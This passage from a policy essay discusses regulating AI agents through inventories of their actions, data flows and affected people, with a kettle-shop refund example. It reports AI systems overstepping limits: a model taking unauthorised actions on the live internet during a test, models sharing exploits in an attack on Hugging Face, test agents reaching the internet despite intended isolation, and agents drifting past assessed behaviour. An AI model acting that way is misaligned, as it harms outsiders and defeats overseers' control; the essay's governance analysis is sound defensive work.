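The definition of an incident matters too. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had deliberately been given internet access, so the incident would appear in a register of unauthorised actions against outsiders but not in a register of escapes from test environments. The number of agents in an incident can also be unclear. Küsters describes many instances of the models sharing exploits in the attack on Hugging Face, so that single incident could involve one agent or a great many.

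### Regulating actions and the people they affect

The main alternative to classifying a system is to ask what it does and whom it affects. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Most agents have much the same architecture, so knowing that a system is an agent reveals little about which rules apply.

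For the kettle shop's refund agent, part of an inventory might look like this:

| Action | Data and connected systems | People affected | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up an order | Customer's order history | Customer | Data protection |
| Writes to the customer | Email account | Customer | Transparency, confidentiality of communications |
| Pays a refund | Payment system | Customer, shop | Payment law |

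Adding an approval click or splitting the agent in two wouldn't remove any of these rows. The inventory would also show changes in use. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. This new use adds a row to the inventory and makes the summariser high-risk, although it doesn't change whether the summariser is an agent.

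The approach works only as well as the rules attached to it. An agent might be neither high-risk under EU law nor part of a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act can still require it to be secure, but Nannini and colleagues find that no EU regime requires such an agent to be safe before it goes on sale. The overnight coding assistant probably falls into this gap. A complete list of its actions wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to provide a working way to stop it.

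A more general objection is that inventories go out of date when an agent can find new actions. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and a harmful sequence may consist entirely of steps that are harmless individually. Some tools are also too broad to list usefully, since "runs shell commands" covers nearly everything a computer can do. IMDA makes a similar point about agents that operate a browser and desktop, which can do anything a person could do there. For such tools, the provider can either write one vague entry or try to list thousands of specific ones and miss some.

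Nannini and colleagues describe agents that discover unexpected ways to use their tools, or whose accumulated memory gradually changes what they do. They recommend keeping dated records of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, and monitoring its behaviour for departures from what the provider originally assessed. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements. This strict conclusion could rule out some of the most capable systems in the fields where the Act's requirements are most demanding.

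Another answer is to use the inventory as a list of permissions. IMDA recommends denying a new action by default if no approval policy exists for it. The action stays blocked until someone has considered it, so the list can't become outdated without anyone noticing. But it is hard to recognise that an action is new. In one of IMDA's examples, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation from a website, and a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval here, but a simple comparison with the list would have let the command through.

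In Anthropic's test incidents, the inventory of outside systems would have been empty because the exercises were supposed to have no internet access. An empty inventory couldn't have closed the misconfigured connection, but compliance with it would have been very easy to monitor, since any contact with a public internet address would have been a violation. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for such addresses only several months after the earliest of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026.
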